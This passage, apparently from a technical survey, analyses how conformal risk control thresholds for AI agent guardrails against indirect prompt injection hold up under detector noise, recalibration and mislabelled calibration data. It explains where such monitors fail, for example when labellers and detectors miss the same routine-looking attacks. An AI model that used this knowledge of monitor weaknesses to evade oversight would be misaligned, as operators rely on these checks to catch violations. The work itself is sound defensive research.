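|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| 2% | 83% | 74% | 53% |
| 1% | 75% | 64% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 34% | 17% |

Reducing the noise before recalibrating recovers part of the loss. If the errors are independent between runs, averaging four runs per action in both calibration and deployment raises the share from 53% to 74%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 80%. This requires four or sixteen times as many detector runs.

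Recalibration can also loosen a threshold. In the earlier case where violations make up 2.5% of actions and the budget limits the violation rate to 2%, noise lowered the violation rate to 1.8%. Recalibrating at σ = 1 moves the threshold from 3.84 to 4.19, and 80% of violations pass again. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on the violation rate, so a rule that picks the loosest acceptable threshold lets the rate rise back toward that limit.

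### Recalibration on recorded agent runs

Rahman and colleagues also recalibrated per-role thresholds at every stage of the nine-stage noise test, in which the fixed single threshold exceeded its 2% violation budget. The violation rate for destination arguments then stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%. With fixed per-role thresholds, the rate was 0.5% to 1.0%, about twice the recalibrated rate at the noisiest stages. In a separate test on GPT-4o over a range of noise levels, the recalibrated thresholds achieved 95% to 100% compliance.

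These rates are lower than CRC should produce. With calibration sets as large as those in the main experiments (145 to 531 destination arguments), a threshold that uses its full budget should average between about 1.3% and 2%. This assumes that the examples are independent, the scores do not tie and violations are common enough. Tied scores could explain part of the gap, because the rule must allow or block all arguments with the same score together. Clipping noisy scores at 0 would create such ties, although it would not affect a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Whatever the cause, the unused budget probably means the guardrail blocked harmless arguments it could have allowed.

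Recalibration did not always reduce violations. When Rahman and colleagues applied per-role CRC thresholds unchanged to new attacks and models, compliance was 100% and the worst violation rate was 0%. After recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions, compliance was 97.5% and the worst rate averaged 0.8%. The old thresholds happened to be strict enough, but only the recalibrated ones were certified for the new conditions.

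### Why ROC-AUC does not predict the cost

Rahman and colleagues measure the downside of recalibration as over-intervention, the share of harmless arguments that the guardrail blocks or changes. They compared several detectors on attacks that leave no verbatim copy of the attacker's value in the text the agent reads, recalibrating for each detector with a 2% budget. The violation rate never exceeded 0.06%. They tested one further score, which compares short runs of characters, on a different attack in which the value was present but disguised.

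| Score | ROC-AUC | Over-intervention | Usable in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, with the attacker's exact text removed | 0.39 | 84% | Yes |
| Similarity of short character runs, disguised text | 0.70 | 64% | Yes |
| Similarity to untrusted text minus similarity to the user's prompt | 0.74 | 77% | Yes |
| Comparison with the same task run without the attack | 0.76 | 38% | No |

The ROC curve plots the share of violations a detector catches against the share of harmless arguments it blocks, with one point for each threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve. Guessing would give 0.5, so the 0.39 in the first row is worse than chance.

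Between the last two rows, ROC-AUC rises by only 0.02 while over-intervention falls by 39 points. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the running example, the same rise in ROC-AUC would cut over-intervention by about 2 points at a 2% pass rate. The detectors must therefore differ in the shape of their ROC curves. The disguised-text row also has less over-intervention than the row with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, but that comparison is less direct because the attacks differ.

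Under a strict budget, only the part of the ROC curve where the detector catches nearly all violations matters, so a detector with a higher ROC-AUC can still block more harmless actions. Suppose one detector scores 94% of violations above every harmless action and the other 6% below every harmless action. Its ROC-AUC is 0.94, but letting through only 2% of violations requires a threshold within that bottom 6%, so the guardrail blocks every harmless action. A second detector gives violations the same distribution of scores as the 40% of harmless actions it rates riskiest. Its ROC-AUC is 0.80, but it blocks 39% of harmless actions when it lets through the same 2% of violations.

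Detectors with very different ROC-AUCs can also have nearly equal over-intervention rates. On ordinary attacks with a 2% budget, the deployable similarity score (ROC-AUC 0.71) and the score that uses the attacker's own text (0.93) both averaged about 16% over-intervention across the six models. Rahman and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends mainly on detector quality, but these results show that ROC-AUC is a poor measure of the relevant quality. An operator choosing between detectors should compare the share of harmless actions each blocks at the required budget.

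Kotte similarly found that improving the ranking of outputs did little for certification. Combining several confidence scores improved ROC-AUC in 23 of 34 configurations, with an average gain of 0.004 across all 34. It never produced a certificate where every individual score had failed. His strongest method certified a combined score in two cases, and in those the combination reduced the share of withheld outputs by only about 2 percentage points.

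### Recalibrating when the scores have shifted

Recalibration can make a guardrail less useful, so Rahman and colleagues propose delaying it until the total variation distance nears the point where a frozen threshold exceeds its budget. For their fixed per-role threshold, that point is about 0.41.

Rahman and colleagues' data give this number little support. The correlation between distance and violation rate was only 0.10 for the per-role threshold, lower than the 0.19 for the fixed single threshold. The per-role threshold also stayed within budget at all nine stages of the noise test, with violation rates of at most 1.0%. Both findings are consistent with some individual runs exceeding 2% at large distances, as long as the averages stayed below it. But they do not explain how they located the crossing, and report no test of how many overruns the rule would catch or how many needless recalibrations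 it would cause.

The 0.41 figure would not carry over to another guardrail anyway, because the distance at which a threshold goes over budget depends on how much of the budget is unused at the start. In the running example, the threshold starts exactly at its 2% budget, so any noise pushes it over. An operator who waited for the distance to reach 0.41 would not act until σ was about 2.3, when 20% of violations pass, ten times the budget.

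Without labels, an operator can measure only the distance between distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance in the bound and can be zero even when the distance in the bound is not. Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from recorded runs that the operator scores again. If those runs have labels, the operator can use them to choose a new threshold instead. A large shift in unlabelled scores is a good reason to check some labels, but the threshold may be unsafe even when the shift is small.

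### Which labels recalibration needs

If only the detector has changed, the old labels remain correct, because whether an action is a violation does not depend on its score. The operator can run the new detector on the old labelled actions and recalibrate. Rahman and colleagues in effect do this in their noise test, where they add noise to recorded scores and keep the labels. If the actions have changed as well, for example because attackers use new wording or the agent runs on a new model, the operator needs labelled examples from the new conditions.

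A budget on the pass rate requires labelled violations, which may be rare. A 2% budget needs at least 49. If 1% of actions are violations, finding 49 means labelling about 4,900 randomly chosen actions, and finding 499 means labelling about 50,000. Staging attacks reduces this work, but the guarantee then covers only attacks that resemble the staged ones.

A high-probability certificate needs more data, especially when the true rate is close to the budget. With 499 violations, the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies a 2% limit only if at most four pass, so a threshold with a true pass rate of 1% would be certified only 44% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels give an 80% chance of certifying that at most 10% of allowed outputs are errors. With fifty separately certified groups, each group needs 450 allowed examples if its true error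 rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

Operators often get labels only for the actions that a running guardrail allows. These labels are enough to tighten the threshold when the budget limits the violation rate. The rule counts violations that score at or below each candidate threshold, and every action the old threshold blocked scores above any stricter one. Blocked actions still count towards the total, so the operator needs to know how many there were, but not their labels. Loosening the threshold requires labels for blocked actions too. So does any budget on the pass rate, because that rate's denominator includes every violation. Even tightening assumes that future actions will resemble the new batch. Kotte proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily, a method that receives outcomes only for released outputs cannot guarantee their error rate at all times unless it releases nothing.

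Unlabelled scores cannot replace the missing labels. In the running example with 10% violations, about three quarters of all actions score below the threshold of 0.946 and a quarter score above it. Either group is large enough to contain every violation, so the same scores are compatible with any pass rate from 0% to 100%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about how conditions have changed, nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy under the new conditions from unlabelled inputs, even with complete knowledge of the old ones.

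Recalibration is easier when only the mix of inputs has changed and each input is as likely to be a violation as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that CRC then remains valid if the operator gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The operator can estimate these weights from unlabelled data, although the paper leaves a full analysis of estimated weights to later work. If the operator treats the score as the input, this condition no longer holds under score noise, because noise changes the chance that an action with a given score is a violation. With 10% violations in the running example, that chance is 0.6% for a score of 0.5 without noise and 2.4% at σ = 1.

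Drift signals can still help engineers decide what to investigate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) says that its method helps engineers understand how a model interacts with changing data but does not overcome the impossibility results. Opoku and Banahene's agent guardrail updates a drift score and an alarm after each retrieval or tool call, but it sets the threshold from completed runs whose losses the operator could evaluate.

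## How wrong violation labels move the threshold

Conformal risk control (CRC) counts violations by their labels. Missing a violation lowers the count k(τ) and allows a looser threshold, while labelling a harmless action as a violation raises the count and makes the threshold stricter. The net effect depends on how many errors of each kind occur among the actions that the guardrail allows.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

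The missed-violation rate β is the share of true violations that the labeller marks as clean. The false-violation rate φ is the share of clean examples that the labeller marks as violations. Suppose for now that, among violations and among clean examples alike, these errors are unrelated to the detector's score. At a given threshold, let V be the true violation rate, the share of all examples that are violations and allowed, and let C be the share that are clean and allowed. According to the labels, the violation rate is

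observed rate = (1 − β)V + φC,

where (1 − β)V comes from allowed violations that the labeller caught and φC from allowed clean examples that the labeller marked as violations by mistake.

If the labeller errs in the same way throughout, the examples remain exchangeable together with their noisy labels. The CRC guarantee then still holds, but for the observed rate. When the threshold uses the whole budget, the observed rate is close to α, and solving for V gives

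V = (α − φC) / (1 − β).

The true rate is within budget exactly when

φC ≥ αβ.

The number of allowed examples wrongly labelled as violations must be at least as large as the number of violations the labeller would miss if the true rate were α.

With a budget of 2% and 10,000 calibration examples, the rule allows about 200 labelled violations. If the labeller misses 20% of violations and never marks a clean example as a violation, those 200 are 80% of the violations actually allowed. The true number is therefore about 250, which is a violation rate of 2.5%.

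Now suppose φ is 1% and the threshold allows 6,000 clean examples out of 10,000 (C = 0.6). The labeller wrongly marks 60 of them as violations, so only 140 of the 200 counted violations are real. The labeller misses another 35, which makes 175 true violations, a rate of 1.75%, and the threshold is safe. At this value of C, false and missed violations cancel out when φ is 0.67%.

If φ is 5%, mistaken labels alone would use up the budget at C = 0.4, so the guardrail has to keep C below 0.4 even if it allows no violations. In the running example, suppose 10% of actions are violations. With correct labels, a 2% budget on the violation rate gives a threshold of 2.16, which allows 98% of harmless actions. With β = 20% and φ = 5%, the threshold drops to −0.14, which allows only 44% of harmless actions and gives a true violation rate under 0.01%.

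The protection that false violations provide depends on having many clean examples. If 90% of the calibration set consists of violations, C is at most 0.1, and a φ of 1% adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the observed rate. Offsetting a β of 20% would require 0.4 points, so the true rate is at least 2.4%. Calibration sets full of attacks are common in research, but missed violations should be rare when the experimenter staged the attacks and code checks the outcome, as in Rahman and colleagues' data.

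As long as the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, the true rate cannot exceed α/(1 − β), its value at φC = 0. With a 2% budget, the true rate can reach at most 2.5% if the labeller misses 20% of violations, and at most 4% if the labeller misses half.

### Equal error rates are usually safe but costly

If the labeller makes both errors at the same rate ε, the safety condition becomes εC ≥ αε, or C ≥ α. With a 2% budget, clean actions that the guardrail allows must make up at least 2% of all examples, which is true of almost any useful guardrail. Equal rates are safe because clean examples usually far outnumber violations. If 100 of 10,000 examples are violations, flipping 5% of the labels at random hides 5 violations and creates 495 false ones.

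In the same formula, εC cannot exceed α, so C is at most α/ε. With a budget α of 2%, C is at most 40% when the flip rate ε is 5% and at most 20% when it is 10%. A flip rate below 2% imposes no such limit, though it still tightens the threshold.

Some systems budget the share of *allowed* outputs that are wrong, and flipped labels hit them harder. If r is the true share, the labels show

ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

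If the label flip rate ε is below 50%, the measured violation rate among allowed outputs is at least ε. Blocking more outputs doesn't lower this minimum, because the number of allowed outputs falls along with the number of false violations. Once ε reaches the violation budget, even a system that allows no real violations appears to use the whole budget.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a system of this kind. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answered 1,172 multiple-choice science questions and abstained when the probability it gave its chosen option was too low. If it had answered every question, 12.6% of its answers would have been wrong. The researchers randomly split the questions in half 500 times. Each time, they used one half for calibration,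 choosing a cut-off meant to keep errors to 10% of the answers given, with 95% confidence, and tested the cut-off on the other half. They then flipped a share of the calibration labels at random.

With correct labels, the model answered 84.9% of the questions, and 7.0% of its answers were wrong. This error rate is below 10% because the Clopper-Pearson bound leaves a margin for chance. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model answered only 8.5% of the questions, and 0.2% of its answers were wrong.

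The formula for allowed outputs accounts for most of this. If the threshold always holds the observed error rate at about 7%, the true rate should be about 6.1% with 1% flips and 2.2% with 5% flips. The measured rates were 6.5% and 2.8%. At 10% flips, the false errors alone use up the error budget, so a threshold can qualify only if few flipped labels happen to fall among the most confident answers. The share answered averaged 8.5%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points, which suggests that a minority of lucky splits produced most of the answers.

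Salem and colleagues seem to have run the label-flipping test on their single global threshold, though they present it as evidence about their hierarchical method, which sets separate thresholds for nested groups. The test's result without noise exactly matches the result for the global threshold, whereas the hierarchical method answered only 47.8% of the questions.

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) ran a similar test on image descriptions written by the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. They split each description into claims and asked the same model whether each claim was true. A filter kept a claim if the model gave "yes" a high enough probability. They calibrated the filter on 400 images and tested it on 100, aiming for an average of less than 10% false claims among those kept. Their formal guarantee is for 17%, because they search many thresholds at once.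 For each noise level, they averaged over 20 random draws of flipped labels and measured errors against the original labels.

With 15% of the labels flipped, the average share of false claims fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. The filter removed every claim from 77% of the descriptions, up from 25%.

| Labels flipped | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | Descriptions with claims left | Average share of false claims |
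|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 75.0% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 46.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 0.1% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 22.9% | below 0.1% |

The image system still produced some output with 15% of labels flipped, while the question-answering system had nearly stopped answering at 10%. The way each study averages errors explains much of the difference. Atabuzzaman and colleagues include empty descriptions in the average and count them as having no false claims, so emptying more descriptions lowers the average error created by flipped labels. Their statistical margin is about 5.4 percentage points, so the observed average has to stay under about 4.6%. When 15% of labels are flipped, correct claims wrongly labelled false are enough to raise the average to 15% of the share of descriptions that still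 contain claims. That share therefore cannot be much above 31%, and it was 22.9%.

A margin of this kind also gives some protection against missed violations. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a calibration rule with almost no margin. In their system, a language model judges which of two responses is better, and the judgement is accepted only if the model's uncertainty is low enough. They set a limit of 10% errors among accepted judgements, calibrated on half of 2,000 human-labelled pairs and tested on the other half. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every combination of four judge models and three benchmarks.

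These results take the human preference as the truth. If labelling mistakes made 20% of the judge's accepted errors look correct, and made no correct judgements look wrong, a measured error rate of 9.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 12.3%. Random slips by the annotators would instead make the measured rate too high. With only two options, they make correct judgements look wrong and wrong judgements look correct at equal rates. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, the same measured rate would correspond to a true rate of about 5.3%.

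All three studies concern question answering, image description or judging, and none involves an agent's actions. The two flip experiments test only random flips at equal rates, a case in which the safety condition almost always holds. They confirm the arithmetic and show how large the penalty is, but they provide little evidence about annotators who miss violations more often than they invent them. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic annotation bias could make the threshold too permissive.

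This bias is plausible for agents. An indirect prompt injection works best when the resulting action looks ordinary, so annotators may miss many attacks but rarely mark a normal action as an attack.

### Why noise often enlarges prediction sets

The idea that label noise is mostly harmless comes partly from research on conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. They used photographs of ten kinds of object, with each photograph labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on 2,000 images using one annotator's label for each, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the majority label, was about 93%, compared with 90% when they calibrated with majority labels.

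Coverage rises because a random wrong label usually falls outside the prediction set. If a good classifier's set contains the k most likely of K classes, it includes the true label at least k/K of the time, while a label drawn at random falls inside it exactly k/K of the time. Noisy labels are therefore harder to cover than true ones, so a rule that covers 90% of noisy labels covers at least 90% of true ones. If 5% of the labels were wrong and all fell outside the sets, true coverage would be 90/95, or 94.7%. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% random flips, Einbinder and colleagues measured about 94%.

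In the same simulation, coverage fell when Einbinder and colleagues changed labels in only one direction. They relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common class, then did the same with the next rarest, until 5% of labels were wrong. The classifier often ranks the common class highly, so a false "common" label tends to fall inside the prediction set and makes the calibration data look easier than they are. Einbinder and colleagues compare this to medical data in which annotators label a few abnormal cases as normal. A guardrail faces the same problem when annotators label rare violations as clean, because β is then positive while φ is close to zero.

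Labels on a numerical scale behave similarly. Noise that spread the values out widened the intervals and raised coverage, but noise that pulled the values towards their mean made the intervals too narrow. A guardrail that limits average severity instead of counting violations could have this problem if its annotators avoid the top of the severity scale.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that calibration on noisy labels has no general coverage guarantee without assumptions about the noise. For any noise that changes the labels, there is a score for which calibration on noisy labels covers the true label less often than calibration on correct labels would. This is because the noise must make some combinations of input and label more common in the calibration data than they really are. If a score rates exactly those combinations as easy, the calibration data look too easy, and the threshold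 comes out too tight to cover the true labels as often as it should.

However small β is, a detector can break the condition φC ≥ αβ if it ranks violations as safer than clean actions, because the budget then runs out before the guardrail has allowed many clean actions, and C is close to zero. But with equal flip rates of 5%, such a detector would raise the violation rate only from 2% to 2.1%. The damage is severe only when β is large, which agrees with Einbinder and colleagues' remark that enough noise can make the failure arbitrarily bad.

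They conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases, but that advice does not carry over to guardrails. One of the cases where they find robustness fails is a rare class mislabelled as a common one, which they call "not uncommon" in medicine. Also, a wrong label that falls outside the prediction set makes the set larger, whereas a missed violation is only dropped from the count. The 2022 paper left open whether conformal risk control is robust to label noise in general. The condition above answers that question for a guardrail's yes-or-no loss when labelling errors are unrelated to the score.

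### When labeller and detector overlook the same cases

In practice, labelling errors probably depend on the score. If an attack looks ordinary enough to get a low score and pass, the labeller may miss it too. The formula still holds if β is the missed-violation rate among allowed violations and φ is the false-violation rate among allowed clean examples. Errors on blocked actions do not affect the observed rate.

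Suppose the labeller misses 60% of the violations that the guardrail allows and never marks a compliant action as a violation. If the observed violation rate is 2%, the true rate is 0.02/0.4, or 5%. The labeller's average performance may not reveal this. For example, suppose 1,000 actions include 250 violations, of which the guardrail allows 50 and blocks 200. If the labeller misses 30 of the allowed violations and 20 of the blocked ones, its overall miss rate β is 50/250, or 20%. Using that figure in the formula gives a violation rate of 2.5%, half the true one.

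False violations may not lower the true rate either. A cautious labeller tends to flag harmless actions that look risky, but the detector also gives many of those a high score, so the guardrail blocks them. In the earlier case with β = 20%, φ = 1% and C = 0.6, the true rate was 1.75%. If all the false violations fall on blocked actions, they offset nothing and the true rate is 2.5%.

In the extreme case, the labeller uses the detector's own score and marks an action as a violation when the score exceeds some value t. No action scoring below t is then labelled a violation, so the observed rate is zero at every threshold up to t. The rule will pick a threshold of at least t, however many actual violations score below t.

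Using related models to label the calibration set and to detect violations is a milder version of this problem. Badshah and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favour longer responses and text that resembles their own. If an operator builds the detector on the same model that labelled the calibration set, the two are likely to miss some of the same violations. Models from different families, or a model and a human, may have fewer misses in common, but an attack written to look routine could mislead them all.

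A test set labelled in the same way would also show a violation rate of 2%, so the operator needs a more careful review of actions that the guardrail allowed and the first labeller marked as clean. In the example of 1,000 actions, if the guardrail also allows 600 clean actions and the labeller marks them correctly, the group to review contains 630 actions, including 30 violations. A careful review of 200 of these actions, chosen at random, would find about ten violations.

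### Calibrating on labelled violations alone

Some guardrails budget the pass rate of violations and calibrate only on examples labelled as violations. This changes the effect of both errors.

If the labeller misses violations at random, the labelled ones are still a random sample of all violations, so the threshold is valid for all of them. The only loss is a smaller sample. With a miss rate of β = 20%, 500 violations yield 400 labelled ones, and reaching the minimum of 49 labelled violations for a 2% budget takes about 61 true violations on average.

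Suppose 10% of actions are violations, so that a pass rate of 2% corresponds to a violation rate of 0.2%. If an operator sets a violation-rate limit of 0.2% and calibrates on all examples with β = 20% and φ = 0, the actual violation rate is 0.25%, which corresponds to a pass rate of 2.5%. Calibrating on labelled violations alone keeps the pass rate at 2%.

Missed violations can bias the measured pass rate when the chance of a miss depends on the score. In the example with 250 violations, 200 are labelled as violations, and the guardrail allows 20 of these, so the measured pass rate is 10%. The guardrail actually allows 50 of the 250, a true pass rate of 20%.

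Examples wrongly labelled as violations contaminate the calibration set, so a fraction of its scores comes from a different distribution. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) show that the resulting error in the coverage of prediction sets is at most that fraction times the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions. The direction of the error depends on which distribution tends to have higher scores.

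For a guardrail, let c be the share of labelled violations that are really clean, p the true pass rate of violations, and h the share of those mislabelled clean examples that score at or below the threshold. A budget of α then means

(1 − c)p + ch = α.

Clean examples normally score lower than violations, so h is larger than p, and contamination makes the threshold stricter than necessary. With c = 10% and α = 2%, h cannot exceed 20%. If the mislabelled examples score like other clean ones, the guardrail can allow at most about 20% of harmless actions.

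In the running example, the threshold falls from 0.946 to about −0.84. The share of harmless actions allowed drops from 83% to 20%, and the pass rate of violations drops from 2% to 0.006%. If all the mislabelled examples instead score above the threshold, the pass rate of violations rises only to α/(1 − c), or 2.2%.

Even a labeller that rarely marks clean actions as violations can produce 10% contamination. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 actions are violations, β is 20% and φ is 1%. The labeller marks 800 real violations and 90 clean actions as violations, so c is 90/890, or about 10%. If only 100 of the 10,000 actions are violations, the same labeller marks 80 real violations and 99 clean actions. More than half of the calibration set is then clean, and the guardrail can allow no more than about 3.6% of harmless actions.

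False violations at least take little work to find. The operator in this last case has to recheck only the 179 actions labelled as violations, whereas the 20 missed violations are scattered among 9,821 actions labelled clean.

### How often labellers are wrong

Most published measurements report how often two labellers agree, which is not enough to calculate β or φ. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label claims about images in two of their three tasks. One person then reviewed 372 of the claims, agreeing with 86.0% of the labels and disagreeing with the other 52. GPT-5.4 had labelled 202 of the 372 claims as factual and 170 as non-factual.

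The effect on the threshold depends on how those 52 disagreements divide. If the person was right each time and all 52 were errors that GPT-5.4 had missed, β would be 52/222, or 23%, and φ would be zero. A guardrail calibrated with that labeller would have a violation rate of 2.6% on a 2% budget. If all 52 were instead factual claims that GPT-5.4 had rejected, φ would be 52/254, or 20%, and β would be zero. The guardrail would stay within budget, but it could allow harmless actions in no more than 10% of all examples.

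Agreement was lower for agent actions, at 73% to 77% for the judges in AURA-Eval. If such a judge labelled a calibration set and made each type of error at a rate of 25%, C could be at most 8% under a 2% budget. If most of its errors were missed violations, the threshold would be too loose instead.

Badshah and colleagues give comparable figures for preferences between two responses. When they could not abstain, judges from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families disagreed with the human label on 12% to 27% of pairs, depending on the model and benchmark. These models date from 2024, so newer judges may do better. Accepting only confident judgements lowered the disagreement to 10% but reduced coverage. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the smallest judge kept 25% of the pairs and the largest kept 54%.

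An operator could use the same approach to clean up a calibration set by keeping only the examples that a model labels with confidence. But the ambiguous examples would then be missing, so the remaining ones would no longer be exchangeable with the actions the guardrail checks in deployment. A 10% error rate among the remaining labels would still be five times a 2% budget.

Human labels also contain errors. In Einbinder and colleagues' data, a single person differed from the majority on about 5% of images of everyday objects, which are much easier to label than whether a tool call serves the user's intent. If 5% of clean actions were labelled as violations, C would have to stay below 0.4 under a 2% budget. Getting a second opinion on each example labelled as a violation would lower φ and make the guardrail more useful. On its own, however, this could also make the threshold unsafe, because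 it removes the false violations that had been offsetting the missed ones. For instance, with β = 20% and C = 0.6, reducing φ from 1% to zero raises the true violation rate from 1.75% to 2.5%.

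## Correcting the threshold for known labelling errors

An operator who knows something about the labelling errors can allow for them when choosing a threshold. The less the operator knows, the larger the allowance has to be. If the operator knows too little, the allowance uses up the whole budget.

### A worst-case allowance

Suppose the operator knows only that at most a share d of the calibration labels are wrong. The labels can hide an allowed violation only by being wrong about it, so

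true violation rate ≤ observed violation rate + d.

Calibrating to a target of α − d, where d is the share of wrong labels, keeps the true rate within the budget α. Conformal risk control (CRC) needs no other change. With α = 2% and 0.2% of labels wrong, the target is 1.8% and the minimum number of calibration examples rises from 49 to 55. The total variation distance between the true and observed joint distributions of scores and labels can replace d, because it never exceeds the share of wrong labels.

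The allowance becomes useless when d reaches α, because the target is then zero and the rule blocks everything. This happens at ordinary error rates. If 10% of actions are violations and the labeller misses 20% of them, 2% of all labels are wrong, which uses up a 2% budget. In the check described earlier, a person disagreed with 14% of GPT-5.4's labels. If those labels were wrong, the allowance would work only for budgets above 14%.

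The allowance is this large because it covers the case where every violation the labeller missed scores below the threshold. Its one advantage is that it therefore still holds if the labeller and the detector miss the same attacks.

If the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, an upper limit on the missed-violation rate β is enough to set the target. The true rate is then at most the target divided by 1 − β, so a target of α(1 − β) keeps it within α. In the same example, the target is 1.6% instead of zero. If β is uncertain, a small audit can supply the limit. For example, if a person finds 20 violations and the labeller had missed two of them, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on β is 28%, and the target becomes 1.4%.

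This correction makes the threshold safe, but the guardrail still blocks harmless actions because of false violations. With φ = 3% and a target of 1.4%, the clean actions the guardrail allows can make up at most 48% of all examples. To allow the remaining clean actions, the operator has to subtract the false violations from the count, which requires knowing how many there are.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

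*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit α. The test uses a language model as a judge to label a large dataset, and estimates both of the judge's error rates from a much smaller set of human labels. It applies to a guardrail if the threshold is already fixed and a failure is defined as an allowed action that is a violation. The limit then applies to the share of allowed actions that are violations, which is slightly stricter than a limit on the violation rate.

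The test starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at least α, and certifies the system only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. It has four steps:

1. People label a small set, and the judge labels the same examples. The share of human-labelled violations that the judge flags estimates its true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 − β. The share of clean examples that it flags estimates its false positive rate (FPR), which is φ.
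2. If the true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α of the large set. This becomes the new target.
3. The operator subtracts a margin for chance from α′ to get the critical value.
4. The system passes if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than the critical value.

For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying an unsafe system, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, where

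standard error² = α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀.

Here n_J is the number of judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled violations and clean examples.

Take a limit of 2%, 10,000 judge labels, 20 human-labelled violations and 480 clean examples. The judge flags 18 of the violations and about 14 of the clean examples, so TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.03. Then

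α′ = 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.02 = 4.74%.

The standard error is 0.80 percentage points and the margin is 1.32, so the critical value is about 3.4%. A guardrail that allowed no violations would still have 3% of its allowed actions flagged. The flagged rate therefore reaches the critical value at a true failure rate of only (3.42% − 3%)/0.87, or about 0.5%, and a guardrail with that failure rate passes only about half the time.

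Uncertainty about FPR accounts for 90% of the squared standard error. Almost all allowed actions are clean, so a one-point error in FPR moves α′ by 0.98 points, while the same error in TPR moves it by 0.02 points. The next table shows the effect of extra data if the estimated rates stayed the same.

| Data | Critical value | True failure rate that passes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.42% | 0.48% |
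| 100,000 judge labels instead of 10,000 | 3.46% | 0.53% |
| 200 human-labelled violations instead of 20 | 3.44% | 0.50% |
| 4,800 human-labelled clean examples instead of 480 | 4.17% | 1.34% |
| Exact TPR and FPR, 10,000 judge labels | 4.39% | 1.60% |

Collecting more clean examples helps a great deal, while collecting more judge labels or violations hardly helps. Clean examples are also the easiest to find. With fewer than about 265 clean examples, even a guardrail that allowed no violations would fail more than half the time.

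Feng and colleagues call the difference between estimated and exactly known rates the "Oracle Gap". They prove that as judge labels accumulate, a test with exact rates eventually certifies every safe system, while one with estimated rates keeps rejecting some of them. They show the size of the gap only as curves, mainly for simulated data with a 25% limit and 100 human labels. None of the practical methods they tried closed the gap. Restricting the estimates to a range known in advance narrowed it, but if the true rates lie outside that range, the test can certify unsafe systems too often.

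### Is the guarantee exact for finite samples?

The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* says that the method guarantees "finite-sample Type-I error control", meaning a cap on the chance of certifying an unsafe system at any sample size. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee, capping that chance at 5% plus a term of order 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with no stated constants. With 20 violations, 1/√20 is 0.22, so the theorem alone does not establish a cap near 5%. The extra term comes from approximating counts by a normal distribution. The limitations section says that this approximation can lose precision for rare failures or very small human-labelled sets, and suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases.

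In the worked example, the approximation is conservative. If the true failure rate is exactly 2%, the chance of wrongly passing is about 3%, calculated with binomial counts. The risk comes from samples that overestimate FPR and so raise α′, but a higher estimate also widens the margin.

A small sample of human labels can still make the test give the wrong result. In one of the paper's examples, a hate-speech classifier had a true error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge flagged all of the classifier's errors and 53% of its correct answers, which gave a corrected threshold α′ of 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large set, which is below α′, so the classifier passed, although a test using the human labels alone would have rejected it.

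### Using the human labels alone

The operator could ignore the judge and count violations in the human-labelled set. If people label 500 randomly chosen allowed actions, the guardrail passes a 2% limit when at most four are violations. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it passes 89% of the time, compared with about 49% under the judge-based test in the example.

The human sample in the example also takes more labelling than it appears to. At a failure rate of 0.5%, finding 20 violations among allowed actions takes about 4,000 random human labels, unless the operator stages attacks. With those 4,000 labels alone, a guardrail with a true failure rate of 1.6% would have an even chance of passing, the same as with 10,000 judge labels whose error rates are known exactly.

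With 20 violations and 480 clean examples, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 needs an FPR below about 0.9% to beat 500 random human labels at a true rate of 0.5%. The judge does better in Feng and colleagues' experiments because their limits are much looser. In their simulations with a 25% limit and a TPR of 0.95, the judge-based test clearly beat human labels at an FPR of 5% and lost its advantage only at an FPR of around 50%. A few false alarms matter little when a quarter of all outputs are failures, but at a failure rate of 0.5%, a 3% FPR produces more than six false alarms for every violation the judge catches.

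### Prediction-powered inference

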